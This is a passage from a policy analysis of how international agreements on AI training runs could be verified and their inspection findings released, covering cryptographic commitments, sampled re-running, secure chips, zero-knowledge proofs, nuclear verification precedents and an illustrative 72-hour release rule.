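The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating. Visits alone would therefore not be enough to check a training run. A starting point is a cryptographic commitment, in which the operator gives all parties a hash of each record but keeps the records. If the operator later produces an altered record, its hash will not match.

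The parties learn only how many records there are and when the operator committed to them. A rival could work out a short record, such as a chip count, by hashing every number up to a million and finding the match, so the operator adds a long random number to the record before hashing it.

A commitment shows that nobody has changed a record, but the record could have been false from the start. To find out, someone has to repeat part of the work. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for verifying training runs, does this in five steps:

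1. The trainer divides the run into short segments. For each one, it saves the state of the model at the start, a list of the data used and the weights at the end.
2. It hashes these records, then combines the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single code remains. It publishes that code.
3. A random draw then selects the segments to check. Because the draw comes after the commitment, the trainer cannot know in advance which segments it needs to get right.
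4. The verifier confirms that the selected records match the published code, loads the saved starting point and repeats the training.
5. The verifier compares its own final weights with the ones the trainer recorded, taking into account how much the weights changed during the segment.

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. The 30-day run on 100,000 chips used 72 million chip-hours, or 7,200 for each of 10,000 segments. If 1% of the segments were false, checking 300 would find at least one of them with 95% probability. This would take 2.16 million chip-hours, which is 3% of the original computation, or 30 days on 3,000 similar chips.

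The false 1% could still hide about 10²⁴ operations, as much as MIRI's draft agreement would allow for a whole training run. An agreement with a cap that low would need many more checks.

Shorter segments would take less computation to repeat, but the operator would have to save more snapshots. At 12 bytes per parameter, one snapshot of a trillion-parameter model takes 12 terabytes, and 10,000 of them would take 120 petabytes. *SciCheck* saves space by deleting the segments that are not drawn. An inspectorate that did the same could not return to the deleted segments if a dispute arose.

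A re-run may also differ slightly from the original even when nobody has cheated, because different hardware can round numbers differently. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact repetition is difficult on training systems built for speed, and allowing a wide margin of difference can leave room for cheating. Whoever sets the margin therefore has some influence over who passes.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the verifier's work by recording a compact fingerprint of the model at every update and re-running about 1% of the updates. In tests, this almost always detected undeclared changes to the training data that were large enough to affect the model. But the verifier needs the finished model and, for some checks, the training data. The method also assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a concealed program on its own machine, which would be risky if the trainer had a government's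 help. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tests a similar method, which combines sealed records with re-running, on fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model).

For a secret model, the re-running would have to happen in a place from which neither side could take the records, such as the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. The operator would bring its records there, software would compare them with the commitments and run the agreed tests, and only the result would leave.

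Harack argues that software has an advantage over human inspectors because all parties can examine the code and confirm that it stores and transmits only what it is meant to, while nobody can check what a person remembers. The parties would still have to trust the building and its hardware. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list building it among the remaining tasks.

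### Secure chips that release only an agreed result

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read. Nvidia's recent AI chips include this feature, called confidential computing. The inspectorate and the operator would first approve a program. The chip would hash the program and sign the hash with a private key inside the hardware, so both sides could confirm that the approved version was running. The operator would then supply its encrypted records, and the program would output only the agreed result, such as "above the limit".

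Harack describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure chips could also show that a training run met agreed requirements without revealing its size or exact test results.

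Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential computing slows a chip only slightly when it runs a finished model. They work for Confidential.ai, so independent measurements would be useful. Training could slow down more because the chips exchange far more data and have to encrypt it. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), which emulated the protection across several chips, found that this encrypted traffic became the bottleneck.

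The main difficulty is that everyone has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. China would rely on an American company's security features. The United States would worry that Chinese engineers could extract the private key from a chip in their own data centre and use it to sign false results.

Harack considers current products probably adequate for commercial models but warns that they were not designed to withstand a great power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that these chips need more research and development before governments can use them to enforce AI rules.

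### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator's computer performs a calculation on secret data and produces a mathematical proof that the result is correct. Anyone can check the proof without learning the data. The parties have to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, rather than a particular chip or building. This would suit equal distribution well, because every government could check the same proof for itself.

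*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses such proofs to test finished models. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then runs the test and proves what the committed model scored. The developer therefore cannot substitute another model or adjust the weights to suit the questions.

The auditor never sees the weights but does know the model's architecture, which some developers would want to keep secret. The developer sees the questions, so the method is poorly suited to tests that contain dangerous knowledge. The proof covers a copy of the model with rounded weights, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

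Inspectors cannot use these proofs to enforce a limit on computing power, because the proofs show nothing about how the developer trained the model. Proving the training is much slower. Liang and colleagues report that an earlier system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, even if each step were no larger. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only changes to a small set of added parameters.

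| Method | What the researchers tested | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints with occasional re-running | Training a 2-billion-parameter model on two chips | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Liu and Sharma |
| Sealed records with re-running | Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model for 363 seconds | About 145 seconds of checking | *ReplayAudit* |
| Secure chips | Running finished models on Nvidia B200 chips | 1–3% lower output | Asad and Grunseid |
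| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | Models with 1.1 billion to 13 billion parameters | 41–131 seconds to prove the main operations, under half a second to check | Liang and colleagues |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Training a small set of added parameters | About 17–31 seconds per step to prove, milliseconds to check | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* |

All of these experiments were far smaller than a training run on 100,000 chips. Re-running is the most promising method for large runs because the inspectorate can check a small sample. The *ReplayAudit* figure looks high partly because it includes loading the model, which would matter less in a longer run. The timings for zero-knowledge proofs cover only the main operations of fairly small models, so it is too early to say how long a complete proof for a frontier model would take.

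### Yes-or-no answers in warhead inspections

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors need to confirm that the object is a real warhead, but detailed measurements could show them how to build one. An information barrier analyses the measurements inside a closed system and shows both sides only whether the object passed the test.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes an information barrier that the two countries began developing together in 2007. The device measures gamma rays from plutonium and checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. The exact ratio, which a nuclear-armed state may want to keep secret, stays inside the device. Each country built a prototype from the same design, using simple commercial parts. In 2012 they tested the system on real plutonium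 at Dounreay in Scotland.

Getting both sides to trust the answer was harder. In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, Norwegians played the inspectors and planned how they might use such a detector. For security reasons, the British hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead container was made. This left the inspectors wondering whether the hosts could fool the detector.

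*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that even the choice of what to measure can reveal something about a warhead. Inspectors could instead compare each object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. But if the template is a fake, matching fakes will pass. Kimpson's power monitor has the same weakness, because it compares all later work with its reference recording.

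*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrates a way to compare objects without measuring the secret information. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston had proposed the underlying method. The host preloads the detectors with the negative of the pattern that a genuine warhead would produce. Neutrons passing through a genuine warhead then add the pattern itself, leaving an even reading that reveals nothing about the design. The inspector randomly decides which detectors to use for which object, so a host that loads a false pattern to disguise a fake risks being caught.

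*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes American work on warhead verification and mentions a recent zero-knowledge protocol from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, so specialists in both countries know the idea of accepting a yes-or-no answer about a rival's secrets. But no treaty has yet relied on such a system to confirm that a state has dismantled a warhead.

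### The loss of independent re-analysis

The less information an inspectorate releases, the less other governments can check. Suppose it tells them only that a training run on 100,000 chips was "below the limit". That is correct if the chips ran at 39% utilisation but wrong if they ran at 40%. Another government's engineers could question the inspectorate's utilisation figure if they had the power and training records, but they would not know from the answer alone that the result was close.

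In the dispute over Lop Nur, NORSAR could not have examined the weak signals or rejected the American and Chinese claims about them if the test-ban network had released only a statement that it had detected no nuclear test.

Governments that receive only a yes-or-no answer have to rely on the test's designers, who decide where to set the threshold, how much difference to allow in a re-run and which chips to count. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the test program ran correctly on the committed records, but not that the program was a good test. If the program contains a mistake, automatic release will send the same wrong answer to all parties.

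A powerful state that could no longer suppress findings might instead press for a lenient test. This would be a poor way to hide a particular violation, because the parties would normally choose the test in advance and a lenient one would also help the state's rivals. But the state could benefit for years if nobody else understood the test's weakness.

Letting governments ask more questions would help them check the result, but it would also reveal more. If a rival knows only that a run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, each well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve that range on a logarithmic scale, so ten questions would reveal the size of the run to within 1%. Sixty governments that each asked one question and shared the answers could work out the size almost exactly. The parties would have to agree on the questions beforehand or limit the total number asked about each run.

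Governments could also examine the test itself. The inspectorate could publish the program and its error rates, and run known violations through it to see whether it catches them. Kimpson tried this with his power monitor, using training that he knew should trigger an alarm. The trial exposed one faulty version of the monitor but missed another, so passing such a trial would be encouraging but not conclusive.

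A neutral data centre could let several governments write and run their own analysis programs on the same committed records, once the operator had confirmed that each program would release only its agreed answer. Agreement between programs from rival governments would be more convincing than one program's result, though all the programs would still depend on the same records.

For now, equal distribution would be most practical for national chip totals, slow power readings from civilian sites, commitments and short technical findings. Training logs, network traffic and weights would have to stay with the operator or inside a jointly trusted facility. In the invented case of the undeclared job, other governments could receive the chip count and signed power readings along with the finding, and check for themselves that the site had enough computing power for a run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations. But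 they would have to trust the inspectorate's analysis of the network traffic, which is the evidence that the chips worked together on a single training job.

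## How a release rule could be written, and what pressure it would withstand

A release rule would have to settle when material goes out, who may hold anything back, and how the parties would know that something was missing, even if an AI inspectorate sent them all only its less sensitive records and short findings. The illustrative rule below combines clauses from existing treaties and internet standards. No government has proposed it, and the numbers of hours and days in it are placeholders.

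1. Operators and inspectors send every party a cryptographic commitment to each record within an hour of making it. At the end of each inspection, every party also receives a signed receipt stating when the report is due.
2. Every party receives the technical finding 72 hours after the inspectors leave the site, in whatever form it has reached. This applies even if the inspectors found nothing wrong.
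3. Before then, the inspected state may ask a panel to withhold details, but only on grounds that the agreement lists. No national of the inspected state, or of a state that requested the inspection, may sit on the panel.
4. Each report lists missing data, refusals of access and withheld items.
5. The inspected state sees the draft 24 hours after the inspection and may attach a reply. Any analyst who worked on the case may attach a signed dissent.
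6. After 60 days, the inspectorate publishes the finding, the reply and any dissents, without details that would help a competitor or an attacker.

### Receipts and public logs

The receipts borrow from a system that protects internet users from fake websites. A browser checks that a site belongs to a bank by examining the site's certificate, a digital document that a certification authority issues. If an authority issues one to an impostor, the bank may never find out. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes public logs that make such mistakes visible. The authority submits each new certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the certificate by a deadline. Anyone who holds the timestamp can later ask for proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator cannot supply it, the operator's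 signature on the timestamp is evidence of the failure.

Deleting an entry is also difficult. The operator combines the hashes of all entries into a single code, and can prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 short codes.

An AI inspectorate could log its records in the same way. The illustrative rule requires a receipt for every inspection because a receipt issued only when inspectors found a problem would amount to an accusation. The requirement also means the head of the inspectorate could not suppress a finding by doing nothing. A report is due in every case, so someone would have to sign a false statement that all was well.

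Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log could show different versions to different users. On the internet, huge numbers of browsers would have to compare the versions they received, but sixty governments could read out the log's code for the day to one another. Logging a certificate also doesn't establish that it is genuine, so a bank that never looks at the logs will miss a fake. Likewise, a log of AI records would help only if some governments checked it.

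A log's operator could also conspire with whoever submits the records. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a working draft from an internet standards body, would have outside organisations check and countersign each log, and optionally keep a copy. A later version of the draft notes that current policies often require timestamps from two or more logs. An AI inspectorate could use logs in three countries that are not allies, so that pressure on one office would not be enough to suppress its findings.

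### Setting the deadline

The 72-hour deadline comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which governs inspections that one party demands at another's site. Inspectors must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their normal place of work. The Director-General promptly passes it to the requesting state, the inspected state and the Executive Council. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days, and the inspectors must finish it within 30 days. The other parties receive only the final report.

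The illustrative rule sends the preliminary finding to everyone because, at the speed assumed earlier, the 20,000 chips in the invented case could perform another 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, twice the agreement's cap. The clock starts when the inspectors leave the site, not when they finish their analysis, so nobody can postpone the report by asking for another test.

The deadlines for chemical weapons challenge inspections remain untested. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) called requesting one "uncharted territory", since no state had ever done so.

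Some security researchers already publish software flaws on a fixed deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in popular software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details even if no fix exists. In July 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after notifying the maker, which product had a flaw and when the 90 days would end. That notice is much like the receipt in the illustrative rule. But a state can expel inspectors, whereas a software company cannot stop Google's researchers from examining its products.

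The rule also needs to say exactly what must happen by the deadline. In *Maximum Merge Delay*, a mailing-list discussion about certificate logs, a participant complained that the original standard never made clear whether a log only had to include a certificate in time or also had to make the entry visible to the public. A treaty that told an inspectorate to "complete" its report within 72 hours would be similarly unclear, because a completed report could still be withheld. The illustrative rule therefore requires every party to have received the report by the deadline.

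### Who decides what stays secret

Under the chemical convention, an inspected state can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons in the draft final report. The organisation's staff then considers the state's proposed changes and, "using its own discretion", adopts them wherever possible. An official who wanted to please a powerful state could agree to every request.

The illustrative rule gives the decision to a panel instead. Its ban on nationals of the states involved copies the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for inspection teams. The agreement might list five grounds for withholding a detail:

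- it describes a training method
- it contains model weights or code
- it identifies a source
- it would help someone attack the site
- it contains dangerous test material

"National security" alone would not be a ground for withholding material. The panel also could not withhold the core of a finding, which would consist of the country, the limit at issue, the estimate with its margin of error, and the access inspectors received.

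A powerful state might still have allies on the panel. Suppose the inspectorate draws five members by lot from a list of 30 experts, ten of whom would always side with the inspected state. The chance that these allies hold a majority is about 19%. If withholding a detail takes four votes out of five, the chance that they can do it alone falls to about 3%. But two members who misjudged a genuine trade secret could then release it to every government, and nobody could take it back. The parties would have to weigh that risk against the risk of suppression when choosing how many votes to require.

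If the panel has not ruled on a detail by hour 72, the core of the finding still goes out, but the first release omits that detail and the report marks it as undecided.

The list of withheld items also has precedents. Chemical inspectors must report how much access and cooperation they received and how far this allowed them to do their job. Screens in the CTBTO's Operations Centre mark missing station data in colour. American courts require a party that withholds privileged documents to describe them well enough for its opponent to contest the claim of privilege. An entry in an AI report might be "item 3: analysis of network traffic, 14 pages, withheld to protect a training method", with the commitment to those pages beside it.

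Publishing dissents would have helped in the dispute over Douma, where an inspector's disagreement became public only through a leak. If the estimate changes after the inspected state has seen the draft, the report must give both figures and the reason for the change, but the rule does not require the release of every draft and email.

The public version would follow another division in the chemical convention, which keeps detailed information in an appendix that stays with the organisation's staff.

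### One case, hour by hour

Suppose inspectors visit the invented data centre and cannot account for 30 million chip-hours. The host is a powerful state, and it objects.

| Time | What happens | What other parties can now prove |
|---|---|---|
| During the visit | Commitments to meter readings and inspectors' notes go out every hour | Which records existed, and when |
| Hour 0 | The inspectors leave, and the lead inspector signs a receipt | A report is due at hour 72 |
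| Hour 24 | Analysts commit to a draft finding of one undeclared training job of roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, then send it to the host | A draft existed before the host saw it |
| Hour 48 | The host replies that the chips were serving ordinary customers. It asks the panel to withhold the estimate and the traffic analysis | Nothing new |
| Hour 60 | The panel withholds the traffic analysis, which describes a training method, but not the estimate. One analyst writes a dissent | A ruling and a dissent exist |
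| Hour 72 | Every party receives the finding, the reply, the dissent and the list of withheld items | What the inspectorate found |
| Day 10 | The host's time for a fuller reply runs out | Whether the host answered the evidence |
| Day 60 | The inspectorate publishes the shorter version | The public can read the finding too |

The dissenting analyst thinks half of the unexplained chip-hours could have gone to customers. That would leave about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, still more than twice the cap. A government that read both calculations could see that the disagreement is about the size of the violation.

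### If the report never arrives

Suppose the head of the inspectorate gives in at hour 70 and shuts down the server. Two hours later, every party holds a signed receipt for a report it has not received. Each party can prove that the inspectorate missed its deadline, but not what the report said. It could calculate from the chip count and power readings that an oversized run was possible. The agreement could treat a missed deadline as grounds for an immediate council meeting and a second inspection by a different team.

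If someone leaked the draft, any government could check the file against the commitment it received at hour 24, provided the leak included the random number added before hashing. Governments could no longer dismiss a matching file as a forgery, although they could still argue that the analysts were wrong.

The inspectorate could also arrange for the finding to be released without any action by its head. At hour 24, analysts could encrypt the core of the finding and send the locked file to all parties. Software can divide the key among nine people in different countries, so that opening the file takes at least five of them. Suppose each has a 70% chance of resisting pressure to stay silent. A single key holder would then release the finding 70% of the time, while at least five of the nine would do so about 90% of the time. If each also had a 10% chance of being willing to open the file early,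 there would be five willing people less than 0.1% of the time. These figures assume that the nine act independently, so they should not all depend on the same government for their jobs.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler safeguard. A state that requests an inspection may send an observer, who can contact that state's embassy throughout. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings, so the requesting state might learn the result before anyone at headquarters can suppress it. For routine visits, which no state requests, an AI inspectorate could choose the observer's country by lot. But an observer informs only one government, which could keep the finding to itself or trade it for a favour.

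### How a state could resist the rule

A state can still prevent a finding by refusing access, but it cannot hide the refusal, because the report goes out at its usual time and describes what the inspectors could not see. The clock for release normally starts when inspectors leave a site, so the rule must also start it when a state turns them away. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. A powerful state might still refuse and accept that presumption if the evidence inside the site would be more damaging.

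Delaying an inspection can achieve much the same as refusing it. Chemical inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country to enter a site. In the meantime, they monitor its exits and can check departing vehicles for evidence. But a data centre's operator could erase evidence without moving anything off the site. Earlier commitments would show that records had disappeared, but could not restore them. The 24-hour limit in MIRI's draft agreement therefore suits data centres better.

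Others can see just as easily when a feed is cut, as they did when Russian monitoring stations stopped transmitting after the Nyonoksa accident. An AI agreement could also discourage gaps by assuming that the chips ran at full load on a single training job whenever data were missing. At full load, the invented site would reach the cap in about 347 hours, or just over two weeks. A one-hour power cut would therefore add little to the operator's total, while a gap longer than 347 hours would count as a violation. American power stations already face a milder version of this rule. When a pollution monitor fails, the operator has to report substitute values, which are set deliberately high if the monitor is often out of service.

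The rule does very little against a state that narrows what inspectors measure. The chemical convention lets a host limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It also forbids inspectors to record information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation, or to keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. These are sensible protections for a chemical company, but a host could use similar clauses to argue that traffic between chips was irrelevant, and the inspectors might then never learn that the chips had worked on one job. The report could list every instrument that the host refused, and the agreement could forbid changes to the measurement rules while a case was open. Neither measure would help if a powerful state had insisted on narrow rules when it negotiated the agreement.

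Pressure on analysts before they write is only partly visible. Once the analysts have committed to a draft, the parties can detect later changes, but they can't detect a calculation that an analyst decided not to do. Requiring a signed report makes such omissions harder, because the analysts have to put their names to something and any of them can dissent. Two teams could also work on the same records and commit to their results before seeing each other's. Single long terms of employment would remove the threat of a blocked renewal, which the UN's North Korea experts faced. These measures would not stop a state that could bribe or frighten everyone on both teams.

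Claims of secrecy can no longer stop the release of a finding's core, though they can keep back some of the evidence. An AI agreement could also copy the chemical convention's ban on using secrecy to conceal a violation. The host might still try to overwhelm the panel by objecting to every page. This would delay the supporting detail and make the finding harder for other governments to check in the meantime.

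A state can still attack a finding after its release, and an innocent state needs to be able to do so. Digital signatures make it hard to claim that someone forged the meter readings, but the state can still accuse the inspectors of bias or incompetence, as Syria and Russia did after Douma. Its allies may agree with it regardless of the evidence, so the finding is more likely to influence undecided governments.

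### False alarms and the right to reply

An inspectorate that reports quickly will sometimes accuse an innocent state. In the earlier example, 45 of the 125 findings, or 36%, were false. Suppose a second team uses the 72 hours to check each finding. If it rejects 80% of the false findings and mistakenly rejects 5% of the true ones, 76 true findings and nine false ones remain, and the share of false findings falls to about 11%.

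During those three days, the chips in the invented case could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the cap. That seems acceptable in exchange for removing most of the false alarms. Baker and colleagues also point out that saving a few hours has limited value if requests for clarification and political discussions take days anyway.

The inspected state also needs some of this time, because its operator may have an innocent explanation, such as a job filed under the wrong customer. But seeing the draft two days before everyone else gives the state time to lobby other governments or prepare a public denial. It could also destroy evidence, though the inspectors would already hold commitments to the records. Withholding the draft would remove this advantage, but then every mistake would reach the state's rivals before anyone had asked the operator about it.

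One day is too short for a complicated answer, so the rule also allows a fuller reply by day 10. The chemical convention also gives states ten days to answer a request for clarification, while MIRI's draft gives them five. If the reply shows the finding was wrong, the correction should go to everyone who received the accusation, and the public version should include it.

The most serious danger is that a government acts on an unconfirmed finding. Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets a party take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These can include cyber sabotage and military attacks on AI hardware. They are meant as a last resort after measures such as sanctions, but a party may skip those measures in an emergency. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines for settling disputes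 partly in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling. Under a fast release rule, a government could receive an unconfirmed finding at hour 72 and treat it as credible evidence the same day.

An agreement that included both provisions would therefore need a clause saying that a preliminary finding does not by itself justify a protective action. It would also need milder responses that governments could use at once, such as the series Baker and colleagues describe for ambiguous evidence. The inspectorate could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site more closely, and then ask to see more than its tests normally reveal. In extreme cases it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips until the investigation ends. The parties could also impose part of a penalty, so that no state could build up a serious violation out of many doubtful ones.

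A pause would stop a real training run without destroying anything. Switching off the 20,000 chips in the invented case for a week would cost about $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour, a rental price Baker and colleagues use in another estimate. The parties could agree in advance to compensate the operator if the finding turned out to be false, which would give an innocent state less reason to refuse the pause.

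If waiting 72 hours would be dangerous, the redaction panel could let the inspectorate release a finding early, to all parties at once. Neither the panel nor the head of the inspectorate could delay the release beyond 72 hours.
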